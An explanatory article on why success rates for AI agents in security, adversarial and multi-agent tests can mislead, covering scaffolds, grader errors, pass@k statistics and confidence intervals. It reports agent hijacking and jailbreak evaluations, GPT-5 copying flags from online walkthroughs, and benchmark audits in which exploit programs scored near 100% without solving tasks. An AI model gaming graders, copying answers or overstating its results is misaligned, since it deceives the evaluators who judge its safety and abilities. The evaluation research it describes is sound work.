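# How reliable are the success rates reported for AI agents in adversarial and multi-agent tests?

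## What a reported success rate is and how it is produced

The success rate of an AI agent is the percentage of attempts in which the agent completes its task. Developers publish success rates when they release a model, research groups post them on leaderboards (public rankings of models by score), and government institutes report them after testing models for hazardous abilities such as breaking into computers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) says the field relies on benchmark scores to decide on release, funding and deployment. Success rates from adversarial and multi-agent tests are harder to interpret than most because they depend on an opponent as well as on the agent.

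An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, together with software that turns its text into actions. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command. This repeats until something stops the loop. An agent's work is harder to grade than a chatbot's single answer because it may take thousands of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

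In agent testing, a *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the final grade. The *scaffold* is the set of tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model. The *harness* is the software that hosts the test, runs the agent, records the run and passes the result to the *grader*. The grader, which may be a program, another language model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded. The *transcript*, or log, is the full record of a run. Some sources use different terms. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, calls a run a "trial" and the scaffold an "agent harness". Many 2026 papers shorten "agent harness" to "harness", so the word can mean the test software in one paper and the scaffold in another.

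### From a task to a percentage

Suppose a test designer builds a simulated network of three machines and hides a random string of characters on one of them. The agent starts on another machine and must find and submit the string. Security competitions for people have long used such exercises, called capture-the-flag, in which the string is the "flag".

The designer begins with the task text, and already has choices to make. Does the text show what a flag looks like? May the agent use the internet? Is the exercise new, or does it come from an old competition whose solutions are online? Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tell what happened with Cybench, a set of 40 old competition challenges. CAISI found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge with help from a published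 walkthrough, and one for the older o3. Agents had also come upon a flag that somebody had left in a configuration file by accident. To avoid reused challenges altogether, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, built their test on live competitions. (CAISI has since changed its name: ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* gives the new one as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

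The success rate also depends on the scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) explains that the scaffold determines how the model accesses its tools, what stays in its working context, how it receives error messages, and when the agent retries or stops. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. The budget for processing text also affects the result. In another study they cite, performance on cybersecurity tasks kept rising with the logarithm of the text processed, up to 50 million tokens (word fragments), so an evaluator who stops the agent earlier will record a lower score.

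During the run, the agent lists the machines it can reach, opens some files, tries a connection, gets an error, tries another, and submits a string after forty steps. The harness records every step in the transcript. The grader then compares the string with the true flag, under rules someone has chosen about whether a stray space makes the answer wrong and how many submissions the agent gets. The evaluator must also decide how to treat a run in which the model declined to take part or a simulated machine crashed.

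With forty such exercises, one run at each and eighteen matching strings, the rate is 45%, and each exercise counts for 2.5 percentage points. If each exercise were run several times, a rule would be needed for counting successes, and that rule can affect the rate more than anything described so far. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, the average score was 44.4% for a single attempt, 61.2% when at least one of three attempts had to succeed, and 28.2% when all three had to. The report may list the 45% result as "Model X: 45%", without naming the scaffold. According to *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), leaderboards for coding agents rank entries by model name, while the scaffold is undisclosed or varies between entries to get the best score.

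An undisclosed scaffold can change a reported success rate by several percentage points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's own Claude Code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three other models on 642 tasks under three scaffolds and found that the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in which runs succeeded, against 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. These results conflict less than they seem to, because when the success rate is near 50%, 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly three percentage points between scaffolds. The scaffold's share of the variance also depends on which models are tested. *ShellBench* tried eleven models, some of them very small, in five scaffolds,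 and the scaffold accounted for 0.36% of the variation in scores. Among the five strongest models it accounted for 16.5%, and the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 9.9 points.

Some of the variation in success rates is due to chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) argues that earlier work had not measured whether changing the scaffold moves a score more than rerunning the same one. Its own tests found real effects only in particular pairings of model and scaffold, and the direction of the effect changed with the model. It also cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, a gap that reflects the connection more than the agent. Similar averages can also hide disagreement on individual cases. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), two scaffolds around the same Qwen model disagreed on 134 of 570 cases, but their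 totals differed by only 16 because 75 of the disagreements went one way and 59 the other.

### Attacking, being attacked, and playing against others

The hidden-string exercise is one of the tests in which the agent is the attacker. In these tests, the agent succeeds if it obtains the flag or produces some effect on the target system that only a working attack should be able to produce. The target is often a fixed piece of software that nobody is defending, which makes the test repeatable and much easier than attacking a monitored network.

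In other tests the agent is the target of the attack, and "success" means the attacker's success. The standard case is agent hijacking, also known as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent will process during legitimate work. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes tests with AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich, in which each scenario pairs a legitimate task from a user with a malicious one hidden in the data. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task, and the attack success rate is the share of malicious tasks completed. A low rate is better for the agent's developer, but it proves little alone, because an agent that did nothing at all would also have a low rate.

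CAISI's experiment is old (it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024), but it shows why an opponent complicates the measurement. The strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model and tried them on user tasks they had held back. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time. Repeated tries also raised the average success rate on five malicious tasks, from 57% after one try at each to 80% after 25. These rates for the same model varied with who attacked it, how often they tried and whether they could learn from its responses, so an attack success rate has no definite meaning without a description of the attacker.

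In the remaining setting, agents compete or work with other agents. In a game, success means winning, and a win rate describes a pair or pool of players rather than a single player. If the players in a pool play only each other and every game has one winner and one loser, their average win rate is 50% regardless of skill. When agents work together, the group may succeed even though one member contributes nothing, or fail because of one member's error.

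Even a cooperative simulated partner can introduce errors into a test. In τ-bench, a customer-service test, one language model plays the customer and the agent must help it while following a company's written policy. Kirgis and colleagues examined the 50 tasks in the airline version and judged that in eight of them, ambiguous instructions could lead the simulated customer off the intended path. In another 13 tasks they examined, the customer presses for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash on these tasks, although the two had roughly the same score for completing tasks reliably. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but the finding is plausible because a test with mostly polite customers provides little evidence of how an agent handles pushy ones.

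### Who reports the figure

An agent often gives the first account of its run in a closing message to the user. It bases that account on the information in its context, such as tool outputs and error messages, and can be wrong about the rest of the world. In Anthropic's example, an agent writes that a flight has been booked, but the real outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. An agent has no commercial interest in the answer, but its training may have favoured whatever scored well, since developers have found that models under reinforcement learning (training by reward) can learn to exploit loopholes in their tasks.

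Developers can see almost everything, including the model's reasoning, every transcript and every abandoned configuration, but they also have the most to gain. High scores on useful work and low attack success rates help sell the product, while a low score on dangerous abilities may make a release easier to justify. Developers can get favorable scores without being dishonest, through their choice of scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, finds that vendors' reported scores on coding tasks exceed the best open-source results by 2 to 4%, and it attributes the advantage to prompt design, selection among candidate answers and computing power rather than to better models. A comparison of published scores makes that explanation plausible but cannot separate the effects of these factors from the effect of the model.

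An outside evaluator has no product to sell, but usually sees less of the system. It may have to run a model in its own scaffold when the developer has tuned the model for a different one, so a failure in the test may not occur in the product. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies, notes that third-party evaluators will often be short of resources. It also warns that evaluators will underestimate a model if they do too little elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do, and that fitting too closely to the test makes the estimate inaccurate in another way. There are no settled rules to make up for these differences. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as only beginning to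 emerge.

### Reported rate and realised rate

The *reported rate* is the success rate given in a paper, system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model), leaderboard or agent's own account. The *realised rate* is the share of attempts that, when somebody checks the outcomes, turn out to have met the real goal within the rules and under the intended conditions. The two rates can differ in two ways.

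The score may misstate what happened in the test, which researchers call a failure of internal validity. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides internal validity into task validity and outcome validity. A test has task validity if an agent can solve the task only by having the ability in question. A test with a flag lying in a configuration file does not meet this condition. Outcome validity means that a positive grade indicates a solved task, so a grader that accepts a wrong answer violates it. Validity does not depend on the agent's motives. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, say what matters for measurement is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no rule in the task text.

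A score may also be accurate and still misstate what would happen outside the test, which is a failure of external validity. Kirgis and colleagues cite work by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass the tests of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. Whether a flaw makes the score wrong or only limits where it applies depends on what the evaluator claims to measure. If the 45% in the flag exercise is meant to measure the agent's general skill at finding its way through a network, a tight limit on steps makes the score wrong. If it is only meant to describe this model with this scaffold and this limit, the score is right, and the error comes from applying it to an attacker that can take more steps.

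Errors in a benchmark can lower an agent's score as well as raise it, and the airline version of τ-bench has had both kinds. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of its tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passes 35%. The empty responses pass because some requests are impossible by design, and doing nothing counts as a correct refusal. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy and errors in the database. When they left those tasks out, the share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents. Part of that rise was to be expected, because the search for faults started from tasks that nearly every agent failed. But they checked each task by hand, and an independent review by Amazon researchers agreed with them on 41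 of the 50.

Broken tools, refusals and strict graders all lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues report that tool errors account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. They also report that a scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and that the UK AI Security Institute had been underestimating models on a cybersecurity test because some of them refused or quietly stopped working. In tests of dangerous abilities, underestimates are more worrying than overestimates, because a refusal counted as a failure can be mistaken for a lack of skill.

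Errors can also cancel out. Suppose that in the flag exercise, the model got two of its eighteen successes from an online walkthrough, and the grader rejected two correct flags over a stray space. The published 45% is then right, although four of the forty grades are wrong. A second model with the same skill that never looked for walkthroughs would score 40%, because it would lose the two copied successes and the grader would still reject two correct flags.

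## Deciding whether a run succeeded

A grader produces a *false negative* when it marks a successful run as a fail, for example by rejecting a correct flag because of a stray space. It produces a *false positive* when it passes a run that did not meet the goal. Every kind of grader makes both errors, and how often it makes each determines how far the reported rate is from the realised rate.

### Kinds of grader and how they fail

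The simplest grader compares the agent's answer with a hidden string, as in the flag exercise. A good flag is too long to guess, so a match leaves little doubt that the agent found it. But a match doesn't show how the agent found it. In CAISI's test, GPT-5 copied a Cybench flag from an online write-up, and that flag matched too. Answers in ordinary language are harder to grade. An exact comparison rejects "63 min" if the answer key has "63 minutes". A looser grader that passes any reply containing the key accepts "not 63 minutes", as well as a reply that lists every possible answer.

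Other graders inspect the environment after the run, such as database rows or files on disk, instead of the agent's reply. Zhu and colleagues point out that such a check must accept every state in which a correct run could end, or it will fail agents that took an unexpected route. It must also cover whatever should have stayed the same. Otherwise, an agent that books the right flight but deletes another customer's reservation will pass. OSWorld, a test of agents on desktop computers, checks only the parts of the system that the task concerns, so damage elsewhere does not lower the score.

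Coding benchmarks mostly use unit tests, small programs that run the agent's code on chosen inputs and check the results. These tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. One task in SWE-bench Verified, a human-vetted version of SWE-bench, is to fix a plotting library that mishandles missing values when fitting a curve to two columns of data. The test removes values from the same rows of both columns, so a patch from IBM's SWE-1.0 agent passed even though it crashes when the columns have different numbers of missing values. According to earlier work cited by Zhu and colleagues, agents can pass about 5% of the benchmark's tasks with wrong patches, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect. Tests can also fail correct code. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, uses tests with fixed time limits, so code that would otherwise pass can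 fail on a slow machine.

Where no program can check the result, evaluators often use a language model as the judge, but these judges sometimes accept wrong answers. In WebArena, a test of agents on websites, one task is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, 53 in total, and the judge accepted it, although the correct answer is 63 minutes. Judges also accepted empty replies to WebArena questions that have no answer, and they can be misled by an agent's claim that it succeeded.

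Human reviewers can weigh context that a program misses, but they are slow, and their mistakes can enter automated graders through the answer key. In BIRD, a test of writing database queries, reference queries were not fully checked if two annotators agreed on them. A later review of 500 tasks found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. Judging reviewers' accuracy also requires a written definition of success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that studies of jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse) seldom give one.

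### From judge errors to the reported rate

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that the grader passes, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of real failures that it passes. Let *a* be the true success rate. Out of N runs, *a*N succeed and the grader passes TPR × *a*N of them. The other (1 − *a*)N fail, and the grader passes FPR × (1 − *a*)N of those. Adding the passes and dividing by N gives the rate that the evaluator should expect to report:

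expected reported rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

A judge that is right 90% of the time can still produce a success rate nearly three times the true one. Suppose an attack succeeds in 5% of runs, and the judge counts 90% of real successes and 10% of real failures as successes. In 1,000 runs, it would count 45 of the 50 real successes and 95 of the 950 failures, giving a reported total of 140, or 14%. About two-thirds of those reported successes would be false.

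The same judge would report a true rate of 50% correctly, but a true rate of 95% as 86%. Its errors raise low rates and lower high ones. Low rates are common when an attacker faces a well-defended system, so a judge that works well enough on an ordinary benchmark may be useless for such tests.

If the evaluator knows both error rates, solving the equation for *a* recovers the true rate:

*a* = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

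In the example, this gives (14% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 5%. The calculation works only if the grader passes successes more often than failures, and it is unreliable when *a* is small. Evaluators would normally estimate the FPR by having people check a sample of failed runs. If the grader passed 10 of 100 such runs, the 95% confidence interval for the FPR would be about 6% to 17%. With an FPR of 6%, the corrected attack success rate is 9.5%. At 14% it is zero, and above 14% it is negative. A hundred labelled failures are therefore too few to distinguish an attack that works one time in ten from one that never works.

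A correction can also go in the wrong direction if it rests on a poor model of the errors. Zhu and colleagues adjust BIRD's leaderboard for the wrong reference queries, which lowers the top entry's score from 74.9% to between 66.8% and 71.4%. Their formula assumes that an agent matches wrong reference queries as often as right ones, which seems unlikely unless agents have learned the annotators' habits. If the top agent never reproduced the mistakes in the wrong queries, every grading error would be a correct answer marked as a failure. Its true success rate would then be about 85%, provided it is equally good at tasks with right and wrong reference queries.

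### Why each system and each attack needs its own error rates

The formula becomes more troublesome when it is used to compare systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers defeat equally often, in 50% of attempts. The judge is 80% accurate on each. Yet the expected measured attack success rate is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the same overall accuracy can come from different mixtures of errors. It follows that the judge counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. A reader would conclude that the first system is safer by 14 percentage points, when the difference comes entirely from the judging.

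Correcting both scores with the judge's average error rates would widen the false gap between the systems from 14 points to 23. With an average TPR of 83% and an average FPR of 23%, the formula turns 46% into 38% and 60% into 62%. It gives 50% for both systems only when it uses the judge's separate error rates for each.

There is evidence that judges treat systems differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook a safe type of reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. In another study, attack success rates fell as the target model's replies got longer, possibly because the judge's error rate depends on length. Language models acting as judges have also favored their own output.

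The judge's error rates on a single system can change with the attack method. Some attacks append strings of nonsense characters to the request, which may lead the model to produce confused replies. Common judges count these as successes, so the attack looks stronger than it is. An evaluator comparing methods would therefore need people to label replies for each combination of method and system. A study of 17 attack methods on eight models, a size found in the literature, has 136 combinations and would need 13,600 labels at 100 per combination. This amount of labeling helps explain why, as Chouldechova and colleagues report, jailbreaking studies rarely give the judge's performance for each target model. Their formula applies only to rates based on one attempt per goal.

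### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Better graders would reduce the need for later corrections. To help designers find faults before release, Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from their own experience, published practice and known failures in earlier benchmarks. Its ten items on task validity include whether the environment is reset between runs and whether the agent can reach the answers. The items on outcome validity depend on the type of grader. A benchmark with a language-model judge needs evidence of the judge's accuracy, and one with unit tests needs a measure of how much of the code the tests exercise. Another thirteen items cover reporting, including confidence intervals, known flaws and baseline results.

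They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and ran experiments to test the suspected flaws. Seven benchmarks had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The table gives the size of the main distortions.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can change the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
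| τ-bench, airline tasks | The grader accepts a reply containing all the data | 40% for an agent that does no useful work |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose string matching and an unreliable judge | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one agent |

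These figures measure different things. The SWE-Lancer and τ-bench figures are the scores that a program built to exploit the fault could get, while the KernelBench figure comes from retesting code that an AI system had already produced. The OSWorld figure is the share of browser tasks that no longer worked (13 of 46), so it is the most any agent could have lost.

Two of the benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined test security skills. One is CVE-Bench, which several of them had helped build. It asks agents to exploit known weaknesses in web applications, then checks whether one of several types of damage has occurred. For one type, the grader looked for a certain command in the database's log, but a command can appear there even if the database never carried it out. This flaw raised measured performance by 32.5%. For another type, the grader checked whether anyone had contacted a particular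 server, which agents could reach directly without attacking the application. The researchers noticed this shortcut because agents passed the check every time. Closing it lowered success rates by 10%.

Cybench did much better, meeting every item on task and outcome validity. It lost points only on reporting, partly because it had no protection against contamination, which occurs when tasks or answers leak to the models being tested. But GPT-5's copied flags show that contamination also affects task validity.

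### The Berkeley audit

A checklist also works only if the reviewer notices the fault. Zhu and colleagues reported no vulnerabilities in the implementation of SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld or MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. In May 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley obtained near-perfect scores on all three without solving any tasks.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that uses the coding agent Claude Code to audit benchmarks. The agent maps how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, searches for eight kinds of flaw that the researchers had collected from past incidents, and then writes a program to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The researchers ran each program through the benchmark's official entry point and allowed it only the information and actions available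 to a model during a normal run, so a high score confirmed that the flaw was real.

They audited ten benchmarks. Besides the three already named, these were SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE and SkillsBench for coding, Terminal-Bench for command-line work, WebArena for websites, NetArena for computer networks, and AgentBench, a mixed set. The programs scored close to 100% on all but AgentBench, where they stayed below 90% because the tasks were too varied for one program to exploit them all. The audit reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. In six benchmarks, the decisive weakness was that the agent shared an environment with the grader or could influence output that the grader relied on.

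None of these benchmarks measures attacks or contests between agents, but security tests use the same kinds of grader. The audit shows how high an agent can score without doing the tasks. It does not show that published scores are inflated by that much, since BenchJack searched for flaws with access to the grader's code. It also does not measure how often models take such shortcuts unprompted.

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the benchmarks with a second coding agent. One round of patches stopped almost all of the original exploit programs, but BenchJack found new ways to score when it searched again. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable, and the researchers concluded that benchmarks with weak separation between agent and grader need a redesign. Three rounds of patching brought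 the share of exploitable tasks below 10% on the four better-designed benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means BenchJack found no more exploits, but a different attacker might.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the corrections as version 2.1. The scores of 19 agents rose by as much as 12 points, so the old version had mainly been failing agents that should have passed. The agents' ranking hardly changed. These defects were in individual tasks, whereas BenchJack exploited the environment that tasks share.

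In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. BenchJack defeated SWE-bench Pro three months later, and Pro has since been repaired. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a post on a blog for programmers, reports that one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 percentage points after the repair closed off leaks. That drop is large enough to change a ranking, but one model's result does not give the average error.

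### The do-nothing agent

A much easier test than an audit like Berkeley's is to run an agent that does nothing and see what it scores. Its true success rate should be zero, so only the FPR term in the formula above remains, and any score it gets is the grader's false positive rate for empty runs. This test requires no language model and takes a few minutes to write. It showed that an empty response scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks. Repeating the runs doesn't change the score, because the do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, had a published result for a trivial agent, which was a search engine.

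If a do-nothing agent scores zero, the grader isn't passing empty replies, but it may still produce other false positives. A real agent's failures look more like successes than an empty reply does, and a grader may pass them more often. The test also doesn't detect false negatives. The do-nothing agent scores 0% on BIRD even though some of the benchmark's reference queries are wrong. Zhu and colleagues also recommend an automatic solver that submits a known correct solution to every task. Any solution the grader rejects is then a false negative. Such a solver would have revealed OSWorld's broken browser tasks, but it would have missed BIRD's errors if its solutions came from the same faulty reference queries.

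Attack tests can include a baseline that sends the harmful request to the model unaltered. In one large jailbreaking study, this baseline succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in some categories of request. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests and found that many were harmless, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly permitted. An attack method's success rate on such requests includes answers that the model would have given without the attack.

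## Turning runs into a percentage

Suppose an agent makes five runs at each of the forty flag exercises, and the grader marks all 200 runs correctly. The agent solves four exercises all five times, another twenty between one and four times, and the other sixteen never, for a total of 72 successful runs. An evaluator could correctly report 36% (the share of runs that succeeded), 60% (the share of exercises solved at least once), or 10% (the share of exercises solved every time). A reader who sees only "Model X: 60%" cannot tell which measure the evaluator used.

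### One run, any run, every run

The *single-run rate*, often written pass@1, is the average chance that one run at a task succeeds. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. So for that task:

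pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks. Each task's value has to be calculated before averaging, because agents with the same single-run rate can have very different success rates on individual tasks. For example, a steady agent that succeeds 20% of the time on every task has the same single-run rate as a patchy agent that succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest.

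| | Steady agent | Patchy agent |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 20% | 20% |
| Any of five runs | 67% | 46% |
| All five runs | 0.03% | 0.5% |

The steady agent fails all five tries at a task with probability 0.8^5, or 33%, so it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. The patchy agent succeeds at least once on 92% of the tasks it can do, which is 46% of the whole set. With enough tries, the steady agent would approach 100%, but the patchy agent could never exceed 50% because it can do only half the tasks. The patchy agent is more consistent, though, because its successes are concentrated on fewer tasks.

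Real agents' success rates can vary much more between tasks than this. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and sampling setting ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. One agent, the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, had a single-run rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 (at least one success in five runs) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (success in all five) of 15.5%. An agent with a 34.4% chance on every task would have had a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. An agent's average score can also stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a coding test in which a mid-range model went through 32 test points five times. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. But it passed only 15 of the points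 every time, failed one every time and varied on the other 16, so its success rate was 97% if one pass in five runs was enough and 47% if all five had to pass.

To estimate pass@5 from ten runs, Bjarnason and colleagues count the ways of choosing five runs out of the ten. If the agent solved a task twice, 56 of the 252 possible choices contain neither success, so the task contributes 78% to pass@5. No choice contains five successes, so it contributes nothing to pass^5. In general, for c successes in m runs, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a:

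pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a shortcut to estimate pass^k, raising the observed success rate on each task to the power k. This exaggerates consistency when there are few runs. For a task with a true success rate of 20%, the shortcut gives an average pass^5 of 0.9% from five runs, about 27 times the true value.

Pass@k is the right measure for an attacker who can keep trying and needs to get in only once, with k set to the number of tries the attacker can make. A defender who must never fail needs pass^k, where success means resisting the attack. For the same set of attempts, the attacker's pass@k and the defender's pass^k always add up to 100%. An agent that resists 99% of independent attempts will withstand 100 of them in a row only 37% of the time. For ordinary work, pass@k overstates how useful an agent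 is unless somebody can tell which of the k answers is right. Attackers can often tell which attempt worked because they can see whether they got the data they wanted.

### 392 tries against one

Mixing these measures in one comparison can produce a large gap even between equally effective methods. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2 13B, an older chat model from Meta, with reported attack success rates of 89% and 31%. The method that scored 89% sampled 392 responses to each harmful request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The method that scored 31% used a single response per request. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The published rates aren't enough to tell whether the 58-point gap reflects the methods, the number of samples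 or both.

The researchers then ran their own tests of how much repetition could achieve. On 100 harmful requests, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, but the rate at which at least one of 49 responses succeeded varied widely between the same settings. This happened because, as with the steady and patchy agents, the average chance of success stayed the same while its spread across requests changed.

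In a separate test on the smaller Llama 2 7B, they used the 160 requests from the large jailbreaking study, many of which they had judged harmless. They sent each request unaltered 50 times, and 83% succeeded at least once. The original study had tried 17 jailbreaking methods on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The best method scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only weak evidence that the best method beats repetition. A new method that gets 50 tries per request should have to beat the 83% that repetition alone achieves, rather than the much lower rate for unaltered requests sent once.

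### How far chance can move the rate

Eighteen successes in forty runs is 45%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 60%. (A method for calculating 95% intervals should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments.) The textbook formula for such an interval, with N runs, is

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / N)

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated data for which they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. When an agent succeeds in every run or in none, the formula gives an interval of zero width, implying no uncertainty. Bowyer et al. recommend either the Wilson interval, a correction from 1927 that standard software includes and that gives the 31% to 60% above, or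 a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that all success rates are equally likely and updates it with the results.

Larger benchmarks give narrower intervals, but they are still wide enough to affect comparisons between agents. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated the same 500-task test ten times, the best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the agent. Scores varied even with the models' temperature set to zero, which should make a model choose the most likely next word every time. This happens because small differences in hardware arithmetic can change a word, and for some agents the standard deviation was above 1.5 points. Two runs at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. A reported gain of two or three points from a single pass through a benchmark may therefore be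 luck.

### No successes in 100 runs

Security tests often end without a single successful attack. If the attack's true success rate is p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100. That chance drops to 5% when p is 2.95%, so after 100 failures the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. (For larger numbers of runs, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.) At a rate of 3%, an attacker would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 tries.

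The 95% is a worst case, not a forecast. An evaluator who thought all success rates equally likely before the test would put the chance of a success in the next 100 tries at about 50%, which is still far higher than a "0%" in a system card suggests. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of getting in, the evaluator would need about 5,800 attempts without a success.

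### When runs are not independent

Everything in the last two subsections assumes that each run is a fresh, independent draw. Five runs at one exercise are not worth as much as single runs at five exercises, because they reveal more about that exercise and nothing about the others. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, divide the uncertainty in a success rate accordingly. For M tasks with n runs each, the variance of the measured rate is

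(B + W / n) / M

where B is the variance of the agent's success probability from task to task, and W is the average variance of a single run's outcome around that probability. Adding runs reduces only the W term.

For the steady agent, B is zero and W is 0.16, and for the patchy agent, B is 0.04 and W is 0.12. With 40 tasks and ten runs each, the standard error is 2.0 points for the steady agent and 3.6 for the patchy one. An evaluator who treated the 400 runs as independent would report 2.0 for both. With a thousand runs per task, the steady agent's error would fall to 0.2 points, but the patchy agent's would stay at 3.2, because 40 tasks are too few to show what share of all such tasks it can do. This limit applies only if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the 40 tasks. For a claim about those tasks alone, enough runs can make the error as small as the evaluator wants. Milletarì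 and Kundu also point out that no number of runs corrects an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

Tasks can also be related to each other. The 600 requests in *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether agents break European law, are variations on 60 originals, and its error bars allow for this. If all ten variations of a request always gave the same result, the 600 would provide no more information than 60, and the true standard error would be about three times the one calculated by treating them as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that standard errors on popular benchmarks grew more than threefold in some cases once the calculation took account of related questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for clusters of related questions is unreliable with few data, and they prefer a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly.

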